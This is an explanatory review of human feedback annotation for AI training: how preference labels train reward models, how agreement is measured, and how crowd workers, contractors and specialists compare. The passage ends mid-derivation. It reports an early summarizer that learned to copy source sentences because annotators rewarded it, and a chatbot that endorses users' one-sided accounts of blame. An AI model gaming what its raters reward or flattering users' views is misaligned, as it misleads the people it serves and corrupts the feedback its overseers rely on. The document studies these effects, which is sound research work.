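# Expert and crowd annotators in human feedback for AI: accuracy, attention lapses and quality control

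## How human feedback is collected and how its quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns only to continue text, much of it containing errors or abuse, so it needs a further training signal to answer questions well. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good story or tactful advice, but most people can read two attempts and say which they prefer, and RLHF trains models on these comparisons.

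The annotators who make the comparisons include members of the public who log on for an hour, as well as physicians and lawyers. All of them make mistakes, which become part of the model's training data. Before comparing these groups, we explain how a single judgement is used and how errors in it can be detected.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) ranks data collection among the most opaque parts of the process. A public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA is a partial exception, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Each item starts with a prompt, typically one that a real user once typed to a chatbot, and two different language models each write a response. An annotator reads both and picks one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response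 2 is much better", or reports that neither response is valid. There is no grade for a tie. The annotator also writes a sentence or two of justification, and may search the web to check facts but may not consult a chatbot.

Three to five annotators independently grade each item. Wang and colleagues keep the three grades closest together, discard the item if those three are too far apart, and otherwise average them. If the average rounds to zero, the item counts as a tie and is not used to train the reward model. After these steps, they had 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators.

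The comparisons train a reward model, usually a language model that developers have altered to put out a single score for each response. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Training then penalizes the model according to how much probability it gave the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the training step widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the step narrows the gap with nearly three times the force.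 A label that contradicts the prediction therefore changes the reward model more than one that agrees with it, whether or not the label is a mistake.

In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. (A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the labelled pairs directly. It depends on the same labels.)

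In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret the 73% as the share of a population that would prefer A, and treat each label as one random draw from that population. On this reading, 27 in 100 careful annotators would choose B without making a mistake. That makes preference labels much harder to grade than, say, labels for photographs of cats and dogs.

### Who the annotators are

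Crowd workers join through open online platforms and are paid by the task or study. Screening is light and mostly automatic. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI assistance, researchers used Prolific to recruit people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had at least some college education, and had approval ratings of 95% or more. They paid $12 an hour and used four test questions, chosen because earlier annotators had strongly agreed on them. Pay and selection vary between studies. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), researchers paid Prolific workers about $18 an hour and selected three people through a pilot that assessed quality and self-consistency.

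Contract annotators have no specialist credentials either, but a company has screened and trained them and keeps them on for longer work. The screening tends to test whether recruits judge as the project wants. The developers of the Polish language models in *PLLuM* (2025) gave outside applicants a test of sample tasks, trained those who passed, and let them start live work only if they agreed closely enough with expert labels. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model of 2022, OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Anthropic, in the same year, chose its crowd workers mainly for the quality of their dialogues with the model and did not filter them by agreement. Companies rarely disclose much more than this. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta described reading,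 writing and guideline tests for the annotators of its Llama 2 model, but gave no number of annotators and no demographics, and it is unclear whether the people who supplied preference labels took the tests.

Specialists have demonstrated training or professional experience in the subject they judge. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science items, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Some firms now recruit specialists in large numbers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes how one such firm, Mercor, hired a writer through an interview with an AI system, followed by a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Pay can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys.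 The median advertised rate across all such work was $50 an hour in December 2026, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a running tally by the job board AITraining.jobs.

Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the cost of a judgement by an AI model at less than a cent. An annotator's degree shows what they once learned, and their approval rating shows that past customers accepted their work, but neither shows whether they are reading the item on the screen.

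### Four yardsticks

The most direct measure of an annotator is accuracy on gold items, which are items with a trusted answer set in advance. Companies also use gold items to screen people. Accuracy works well as a measure for arithmetic or drug doses. When annotators compare two jokes, however, the trusted answer is someone's opinion, so the score measures agreement with that person, such as a researcher or a senior annotator.

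Agreement with a reference person barely distinguishes careful annotators from random ones when the items are close calls. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a careful annotator and a careful reference person will agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Someone who flips a coin will agree with the reference person with probability 0.5. It would take a great many such items to tell the two annotators apart.

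A third approach does without a reference person and compares annotators with each other. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two of them give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to misread, because two people who guess will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two annotators, Ana and Ben, who each judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Ben prefers A | Ben prefers B | Total |
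|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana prefers B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, an agreement rate of 0.70. Ana chooses A half the time and Ben chooses it 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated they would still agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

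κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when one answer is common. If two people each mark 90% of responses harmless and agree on 90% of all responses, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

Weighted kappa, a common refinement, treats a large disagreement ("much better" against "much worse") as worse than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha, also common, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two annotators, missing data and graded answers. On simple data, kappa and alpha are nearly equal. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle ride-hailing requests, two salaried annotators agreed on 78.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663.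 There were only 23 pairs, so a single changed answer would have moved the agreement rate by more than four percentage points.

Published agreement figures also depend on what data the researchers removed before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 after dropping outlying grades and contentious items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept the disagreements in two similar datasets and found agreement of 0.268 and 0.389. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept the three closest of up to five labels and human reviewers checked the work.

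Some of that rise is probably real correction, but some of it comes from selecting labels that agree. If five annotators chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always pick the same response, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement on every item. A high kappa after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the annotators judged the responses well.

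The last measure is an annotator's agreement with themselves, found by showing them the same item twice, some time apart, and comparing the answers. Liu and colleagues favour it because it needs no expert and no gold answer, although they allow that even a careful person will sometimes waver on a close call. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses, once by choosing between the two and once by rating each response separately. On the direct choice, two students agreed on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. A student's own two verdicts on a pair matched only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. That figure partly reflects the change of format, but it still suggests that not all the disagreement between annotators comes from differences between them.

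### Agreeing and being wrong together

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A long response says a normal dose is fine, while a two-line response correctly warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If two annotators who know nothing about drugs judge 100 pairs of drug-safety answers by always choosing the longer one, they will agree on all 100. Their kappa will be 1, provided the longer answer sometimes comes first and sometimes second. Each will also make the same choices on a repeat test. But if length is unrelated to correctness, both will score about 50% on gold items, which is no better than chance.

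Agreement statistics would not reveal a wrong label caused by a habit the annotators share, and adding ten more annotators with the same habit would only make the label look more secure. Such a habit is plausible. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than the students did when labelling the same data, which they took as a possible sign of shared bias.

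### Four sources of a bad label

An annotator who picks the reassuring ibuprofen answer may not know about the interaction. She may know about it but have skimmed the two responses at the end of a long session. Or she may have been told to choose the more "helpful" response and taken that to mean the kinder one. If both responses instead gave the correct warning, one in two lines and the other in a page, the choice would be a matter of taste, and the label would be "bad" only in the sense that it differed from somebody else's.

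The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. Zhang and colleagues reviewed examples by hand and concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved things like the length or complexity of a response or a vague prompt, which they attributed to individual preference more than to annotator error. This is good evidence that taste matters a lot, but weaker evidence that carelessness is rare, because they inferred the causes from the texts, which don't show whether an annotator was paying attention. If someone clicks at random on a pair where one response is much longer, any resulting disagreement looks just like one about length.

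Annotators may also disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their tastes differ, and these two causes are easy to confuse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator may answer consistently, so repeating the items won't reveal the problem. They recommend clarifying the question. If annotators understand the question the same way but value different things, clearer wording won't produce agreement, and the developer has to decide whether to keep the disagreement in the data and whose judgement should count.

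Missing knowledge and attention lapses both produce wrong answers to questions that have right ones, and on gold items they can look identical. Repeating the items tends to distinguish them. An annotator who believes ibuprofen is harmless will say so twice, while one who clicks at random both times will contradict herself on about half the items. Liu and colleagues model a lapse this way, as a coin flip on the share of items that the annotator doesn't judge with care. The two problems also respond to different remedies. Random slips by different people partly cancel when several of them label the same item, and shorter sessions or attention checks may prevent some slips. None of that helps if nobody in the group knows about warfarin. The developer then needs a pharmacist, or at least a reliable reference that annotators can consult, though a pharmacist can still make careless errors five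 hours into a session.

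## How closely paid annotators match the researchers who set the task

Much of what annotators judge requires no specialist knowledge. Anyone who reads English can compare two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies to a request for career advice. These comparisons seldom have a provably right answer, so developers check annotators' choices against those of the researchers who designed the task and wrote its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic published several of these checks between 2019 and 2022.

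### From outsourced labels to managed contractors

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful tone and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The data company Scale AI supplied the annotators, who read four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. To assess the labels, two of the researchers judged a sample of 100 items that annotators had already labelled. A researcher and an annotator chose the same text 44% of the time on story continuations and 38% of the time on Reddit summaries, each with a standard error of five percentage points. The researchers agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% for researchers against annotators, but in the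 more detailed appendix those are the rates at which annotators agreed with each other.)

Part of the gap on summaries seems to have come from annotators taking a shortcut. A model trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the Reddit post, and annotators preferred its output to the human-written summary for 96% of posts. The researchers had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was quick. Annotators agreed with each other on 46% of Reddit items, more often than they agreed with the researchers. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern, although the difference is small for a sample of 100. Labels also went straight into a training run already under way, so a careless annotator's work could reach the reward model before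 Scale noticed.

The next year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to Reddit summaries and managed the annotators directly. They collected labels in large batches and asked annotators to choose between two summaries instead of four. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of items, and for some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. These annotators could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. They also had to write down how they understood each summary before seeing the original post, because vague wording is easy to miss once you have read the post.

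Annotators agreed with researchers on about 73% of pairs (±3 points) across the whole training set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the subset that researchers had judged most often, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time (±2), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4).

### Question answering and chat

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, kept the hands-on approach for a slower task, comparing paragraph-length answers that a model had written after searching the web. They used 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, and gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Annotators checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The researchers judged about 100 of the same items. They agreed with annotators 74% of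 the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time.

InstructGPT widened the range of tasks to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The entry test assessed whether candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings, spotted sensitive content and wrote careful replies to delicate prompts. Those who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). OpenAI also hired a second group through the same firms, without the test, to see whether the model pleased people who had not helped to train it. Members of this second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

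For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers kept those in this group whose conversations were most varied and sophisticated, because they expected people who write well to judge well too. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

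| Task | Choice | Annotator and researcher | Two annotators | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 | Best of four | 44% | 38% | 62% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Best of four | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, all training data | Better of two | 73% | 72% | – |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, subset | Better of two | 77% | – | 73% |
| WebGPT answers, 2021 | Better of two, or equal | 74% | 73% | – |
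| InstructGPT responses, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine | – | 73% | – |
| Anthropic chats, 2022 | Better of two | 63% | – | – |

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

After correcting for guessing, Anthropic's crowd workers matched the researchers about as closely as Scale's annotators had in 2019. The raw agreement rates in the table, 63% and 44%, are further apart because Scale's annotators had four options, so guessing would have matched the researchers 25% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's workers. A kappa-style correction gives (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.25 for Scale's story continuations and (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26 for Anthropic's chats.

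How ties are counted can matter just as much. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could answer "no preference", and did so 20% of the time. Their agreement rate is 59% if only identical answers count as agreement, and 81% if a "no preference" from either student also counts. Nakano and colleagues gave half credit when one person was neutral and the other was not, which would give the students 70%. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every pair on which either person was indifferent, which would give the students about 72%. The same labels can therefore produce rates from 59% to 81%, a wider range than that of the two-option results in the table.

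Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. Within one project, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient annotators compared two outputs of the same model, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human-written one. Anthropic left out pairs on which the worker had only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier, so its 63% may slightly overstate how often workers and researchers agree.

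The difficulty of a pair also depends on how annotators are asked to judge it. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged every pair both by direct choice and by separate ratings, and the items they disagreed on most in each format overlapped by only about 25%.

### The researchers' own disagreement as a ceiling

On the Reddit summaries, two researchers who had designed the task together agreed only 73% of the time, so an annotator who agreed with a researcher 75% of the time was about as good a match as a colleague would have been. OpenAI later used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off when screening InstructGPT's annotators, which was demanding if its researchers disagreed about as often on those prompts.

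Annotators agreed with researchers four points more often than researchers agreed with each other. The difference is within the margin of error, but it could also be real. Suppose that each researcher picks the group's more popular answer on 84% of pairs, and that their departures from it are independent. Two researchers will then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, the observed rate. An annotator who always picked the popular answer would match any one researcher 84% of the time. Researcher agreement is therefore a practical ceiling for someone as inconsistent as the researchers, but a more consistent person can exceed it. A majority vote of several annotators can also exceed it, and in this project voting raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

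The ceiling on agreement also depends on whether the researchers confer. Judging alone, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise presumably came from one researcher pointing out a detail that another had missed, and some may have come from politeness or persuasion. Either way, a researcher's quick solo judgment is a rather noisy gold standard, and an annotator who disagrees with it has not necessarily made a mistake.

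Anthropic's 63% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two of its researchers would have agreed on the same chats. Higher agreement was probably possible, because the company's largest reward model, trained to predict the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. A model trained on many labels can average out some of the random errors in them.

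### What training, feedback and selection changed

The two Reddit projects are the best evidence that management helps. After correction for guessing, agreement among researchers was about the same in both years (0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020), which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between hired annotators and researchers across the training data rose from 0.17, far below the researchers' own level, to 0.46, which left no clear gap.

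It is much harder to tell which change was responsible, because Stiennon and colleagues introduced training, feedback, a minimum standard and batch collection together, and dismissed the weakest performers as they went. They did test one kind of selection separately. Leaving out the labels of workers who agreed less often with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Dropping labels that annotators had given with low confidence made it worse, because those labels were still useful for training, though less so than confident ones.

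This result is a reason for caution about discarding data, but it doesn't show that screening is pointless. The researchers tried removing labels from annotators who had already passed the training stage, so even the worst of them were probably doing the task in earnest. Removing their labels also left less data to learn from. The result might have been different if the pool had included people who clicked at random.

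InstructGPT's second group of annotators skipped the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more than those who passed it. This looks like stronger evidence against screening, but annotators can agree because they share habits, not only because they are careful, as the copying episode suggests. OpenAI also designed the test partly to find people alert to the sensitivities of different groups, and such people might well disagree more.

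Anthropic's researchers chose not to manage their workers closely. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The labels did produce a usable reward model, but workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though checking a link takes seconds and the researchers had told them in the instructions that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected much fact-checking from them.

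### How much of the disagreement is error

Even well-managed annotators differed from researchers on about a quarter of pairs, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which differences were mistakes and which were matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell them apart in two datasets of open-ended chat requests, and attributed most disagreement to taste. MultiPref has four labels per pair from 189 Prolific workers, and the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators. Among pairs on which at least one annotator felt strongly, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

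The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes from a list of ten, sometimes several to one disagreement. A difference in length was a cause of 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, formatting of 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt of 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, such as invented facts, were a cause of 14% and 24%. Multiplying the percentages for mistakes by the share of pairs in dispute suggests that annotators split over a faulty response in about 6 of every 100 pairs in each dataset.

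That number is small, but it is not a count of annotators' errors. Some annotators in those disagreements missed the mistake, while others may have seen it and thought it minor. If all the annotators missed a mistake, they may well have agreed, and the pair would not appear in the sample. The causes of disagreement are also partly a matter of opinion. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

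The 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached by talking is also hard to reconcile with the idea that most disagreement is taste, since people rarely settle matters of taste so completely in conversation. The difference may come from the tasks. OpenAI's researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can't read the original. One prompt in MultiPref asks for advice on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and it comes with no comparable standard for how long the answer should be. Where a task has a clear criterion, more of the disagreement is likely to be error that training or discussion can remove.

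When developers keep only the majority's choice, the training data no longer shows that annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. The researchers tested how often a model would rank a random pair of responses that divided annotators as more contentious than a random pair on which they agreed. Guessing would score 50%. On the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 46%, while a model that learned both an average score and a spread for each response scored 62% and was just as accurate at predicting which response people preferred.

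### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer figures are hard to compare with the old ones. The agreement rates quoted earlier for HelpSteer3 (2025) and RideWay (2026) compare annotators with each other, so they don't measure how closely either group followed the researchers' intentions. PLLuM's developers compared their recruits with experts, but they used the comparison as an entry test.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's 2025 study allows a more direct comparison, because its 720 pairs came from Anthropic's 2022 data. Its student annotators had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality". With half credit for ties, they agreed with each other about 70% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. The samples differ, and Anthropic suspected that its own was unrepresentative, since its reward model also did worse than usual on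 it. Still, the students' result suggests that the conversations alone don't explain the low 2022 figure. Crowd workers and researchers may have had different ideas of what "helpful" meant, or the workers may have been less careful.

Agreement on everyday tasks may also fall as models improve, even if annotators stay equally good. Anthropic's reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both replies were of high quality. The researchers gave several possible reasons, including that the training data had too few such pairs and that telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability.

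## Specialists and crowd workers compared on tasks that need expertise

Most people can say which of two Reddit summaries they prefer, but far fewer can tell whether a translation has changed a sentence's meaning, or whether a reply to someone in distress will comfort them or seem dismissive. Several research teams have compared specialists and crowd workers on tasks like these.

Most of these comparisons use the specialists' judgements as the reference answers, so a low score for crowd workers shows that they disagreed with the specialists, but not that their judgements were worse.

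### Emotional support

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. Each dataset had its own questionnaire. The four questionnaires had 21 questions in total, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. Three experts, two senior professors of communication and one junior scholar, answered every question independently, producing 3,150 annotations. All three were among the paper's authors. The 2,844 crowd annotations came partly from the original datasets and partly from 150 people the researchers recruited on Prolific.

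Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average rating. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the values it lists for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.) Averages vary less than single judgements, so one crowd worker would probably have agreed with one expert even less.

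The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Carelessness could explain some of this, because anyone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will rate a very poor reply too highly. But the written explanations suggest many crowd workers read the replies and understood them differently from the experts. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others marked it as validating, encouraging or understanding.

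This kind of reversal was common. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Such a disagreement is more likely when a conversation has more annotators, and some had 11 crowd workers, but the median was three, the same as the number of experts.

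Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judged what the supporters wrote. But the crowd may not have been wrong. On six questions that the people seeking support also rated, the crowd agreed with them more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues think politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the support seekers' ratings, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that either group was accurate.

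In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to look for nine behaviours in replies that a chatbot, GPT-5.6, had written to Reddit users who were venting or seeking advice. The behaviours fall into three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be fair, but it can also reinforce a one-sided view. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she despises them, a chatbot that agrees may sound kind but make matters worse.

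Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently judged 60 replies. On Prolific, 94 American adults without this training each judged three replies to one post, using the same questions adapted for lay people. Each reply received about three lay ratings.

| Behaviour | Two trained annotators | Two lay annotators | Lay average and trained average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
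| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The figures for two lay annotators are intraclass correlations, which can be read much like the weighted kappas in the other columns. Lay annotators agreed with one another far less than the trained ones did. Averaging the lay ratings helped a great deal, and on endorsement the lay average matched the trained average about as well as the trained annotators matched each other. The endorsement comparison is uncertain, though, because the trained annotators' agreement was low, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

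Lay annotators often missed endorsement altogether. The two trained annotators agreed on 30 instances, and a majority of lay annotators spotted 18 of them (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). These should have been the clearer cases, since both trained annotators noticed them. False alarms were less common. Where both trained annotators saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

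The lay annotators also rated how helpful each reply was, which is closer to what developers ask for when they collect preference labels. In a much larger sample of replies, Chi and colleagues had found that the chatbot endorsed more and reframed less when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist. Lay annotators gave the friend and therapist replies average helpfulness scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The difference was well under the half point that the researchers had set in advance as negligible, so a reward model trained on those scores would learn almost nothing about endorsement.

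### Summaries, translations and fiction

Crowd workers may also form one overall judgement when asked to rate several qualities separately. SummEval, a public dataset from 2021, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts with a background in summarization research and five Mechanical Turk workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. To see whether each group distinguished the four criteria, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria, as if a summary's coherence scores and its fluency scores came from two different people. A rater who gave each summary the same score on all four criteria would have an alpha of 1.

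Alpha between pairs of criteria averaged 0.45 for the crowd workers, with all six pairs between 0.36 and 0.57, so they seem mostly to have scored all four criteria from one overall impression. The experts' alpha averaged only 0.05. Their coherence scores tended to go with relevance (0.52) and their consistency scores with fluency (0.43), while the other four pairs were slightly negative. The experts could therefore mark a summary as accurate and well written but badly organized.

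That impression had little relation to the experts' ratings. Alpha between the crowd's median and the experts' median was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The negative values probably make the crowd look worse than it was. The experts gave 86% of summaries a perfect 5 for fluency, while the crowd's most common score on every criterion was 4. Alpha penalizes such an offset even if both groups put the summaries in a similar order. The near-zero value for relevance is harder to explain this way, because the two groups' average scores for relevance were similar.

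Careless clicking doesn't fully explain these results either, because people who answered without reading would have agreed with one another much less than the crowd workers did. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round of rating and 0.71 after a second, corrective round. The crowd workers evidently shared some view of what made a good summary, and a developer who looked only at agreement after the first round would have preferred their labels.

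Translation offers a cleaner comparison, because crowd workers and professionals used the same rating scale. For Freitag and colleagues' *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), 276 crowd workers and six professional translators scored English-to-German translations from 0 to 6. The translations came from a 2020 competition for machine translation systems, and the researchers mixed in three human translations, one of which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could.

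| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals scored the best machine system 1.21 points below the best human translation, while the crowd scored it only 0.20 points below. The professionals also ranked the paraphrase above every machine system, whereas the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. For Chinese-to-English, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked the human translations in the top two places. Each professional score was an average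 of three ratings and each crowd score was a single rating, but with more than 1,400 passages per system, chance is unlikely to have caused gaps this large.

Machine translation has changed a great deal since 2020, so the result is weak evidence of how good it is now. But it shows that the choice of annotators can determine whether machine translation appears to be as good as human translation. A little expertise may not be enough. The competition's own English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrase last of the ten.

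Trained and general readers also differ in their preferences for fiction, where mistakes are less clear-cut than in translation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by human writers and AI systems, using 10,920 judgements from 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the AI systems were given only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers tended to favour the AI excerpts on writing quality, choosing them 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with one another more on writing quality. Their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, which is barely above chance.

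Experts and untrained readers differed much less in their preferences once the AI was trained further on a particular author's books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that when the AI worked from a prompt, the two groups differed by 38.7 percentage points in how often they preferred human writing. After the further training, the difference fell to 6.7 points, and both groups now preferred the AI's excerpts. The researchers suggest that this training removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to tell AI writing from human writing. If so, much of the experts' advantage came from noticing those flaws.

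### Judging by what shows

An annotator who can't check a claim still has to submit an answer, so she may judge the response by how fluent, long or confident it is. This is often sensible in daily life, where people who know a subject tend to talk about it fluently. It is riskier with language models, because they can write fluently about anything.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an early test of whether an answer's assertiveness affects how well crowd workers spot its errors. The researchers instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers reported with those that experts found. Crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, and they were less likely to notice errors in assertive answers. This pattern held whether the researchers grouped answers by the instruction given to the model or by how assertive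 people thought they sounded.

Laypeople can also struggle to tell good medical answers from weaker ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three systems on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. The study was small, and the laypeople rated qualities such as trust and ease of understanding, so it doesn't measure how well they could have judged accuracy.

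It does suggest that laypeople's impressions can either agree or conflict with physicians' judgments. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. An annotator who relied on clarity would therefore have been misled about ChatGPT's answers, while one who relied on trust would have judged Gemini's reasonably well.

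A simple model shows how much depends on whether the visible cue happens to be right. Suppose each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, and one of the two sounds more confident. Let k be the weight an annotator gives to correctness, which depends on knowledge, and let c be the weight given to confidence. With the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry model:

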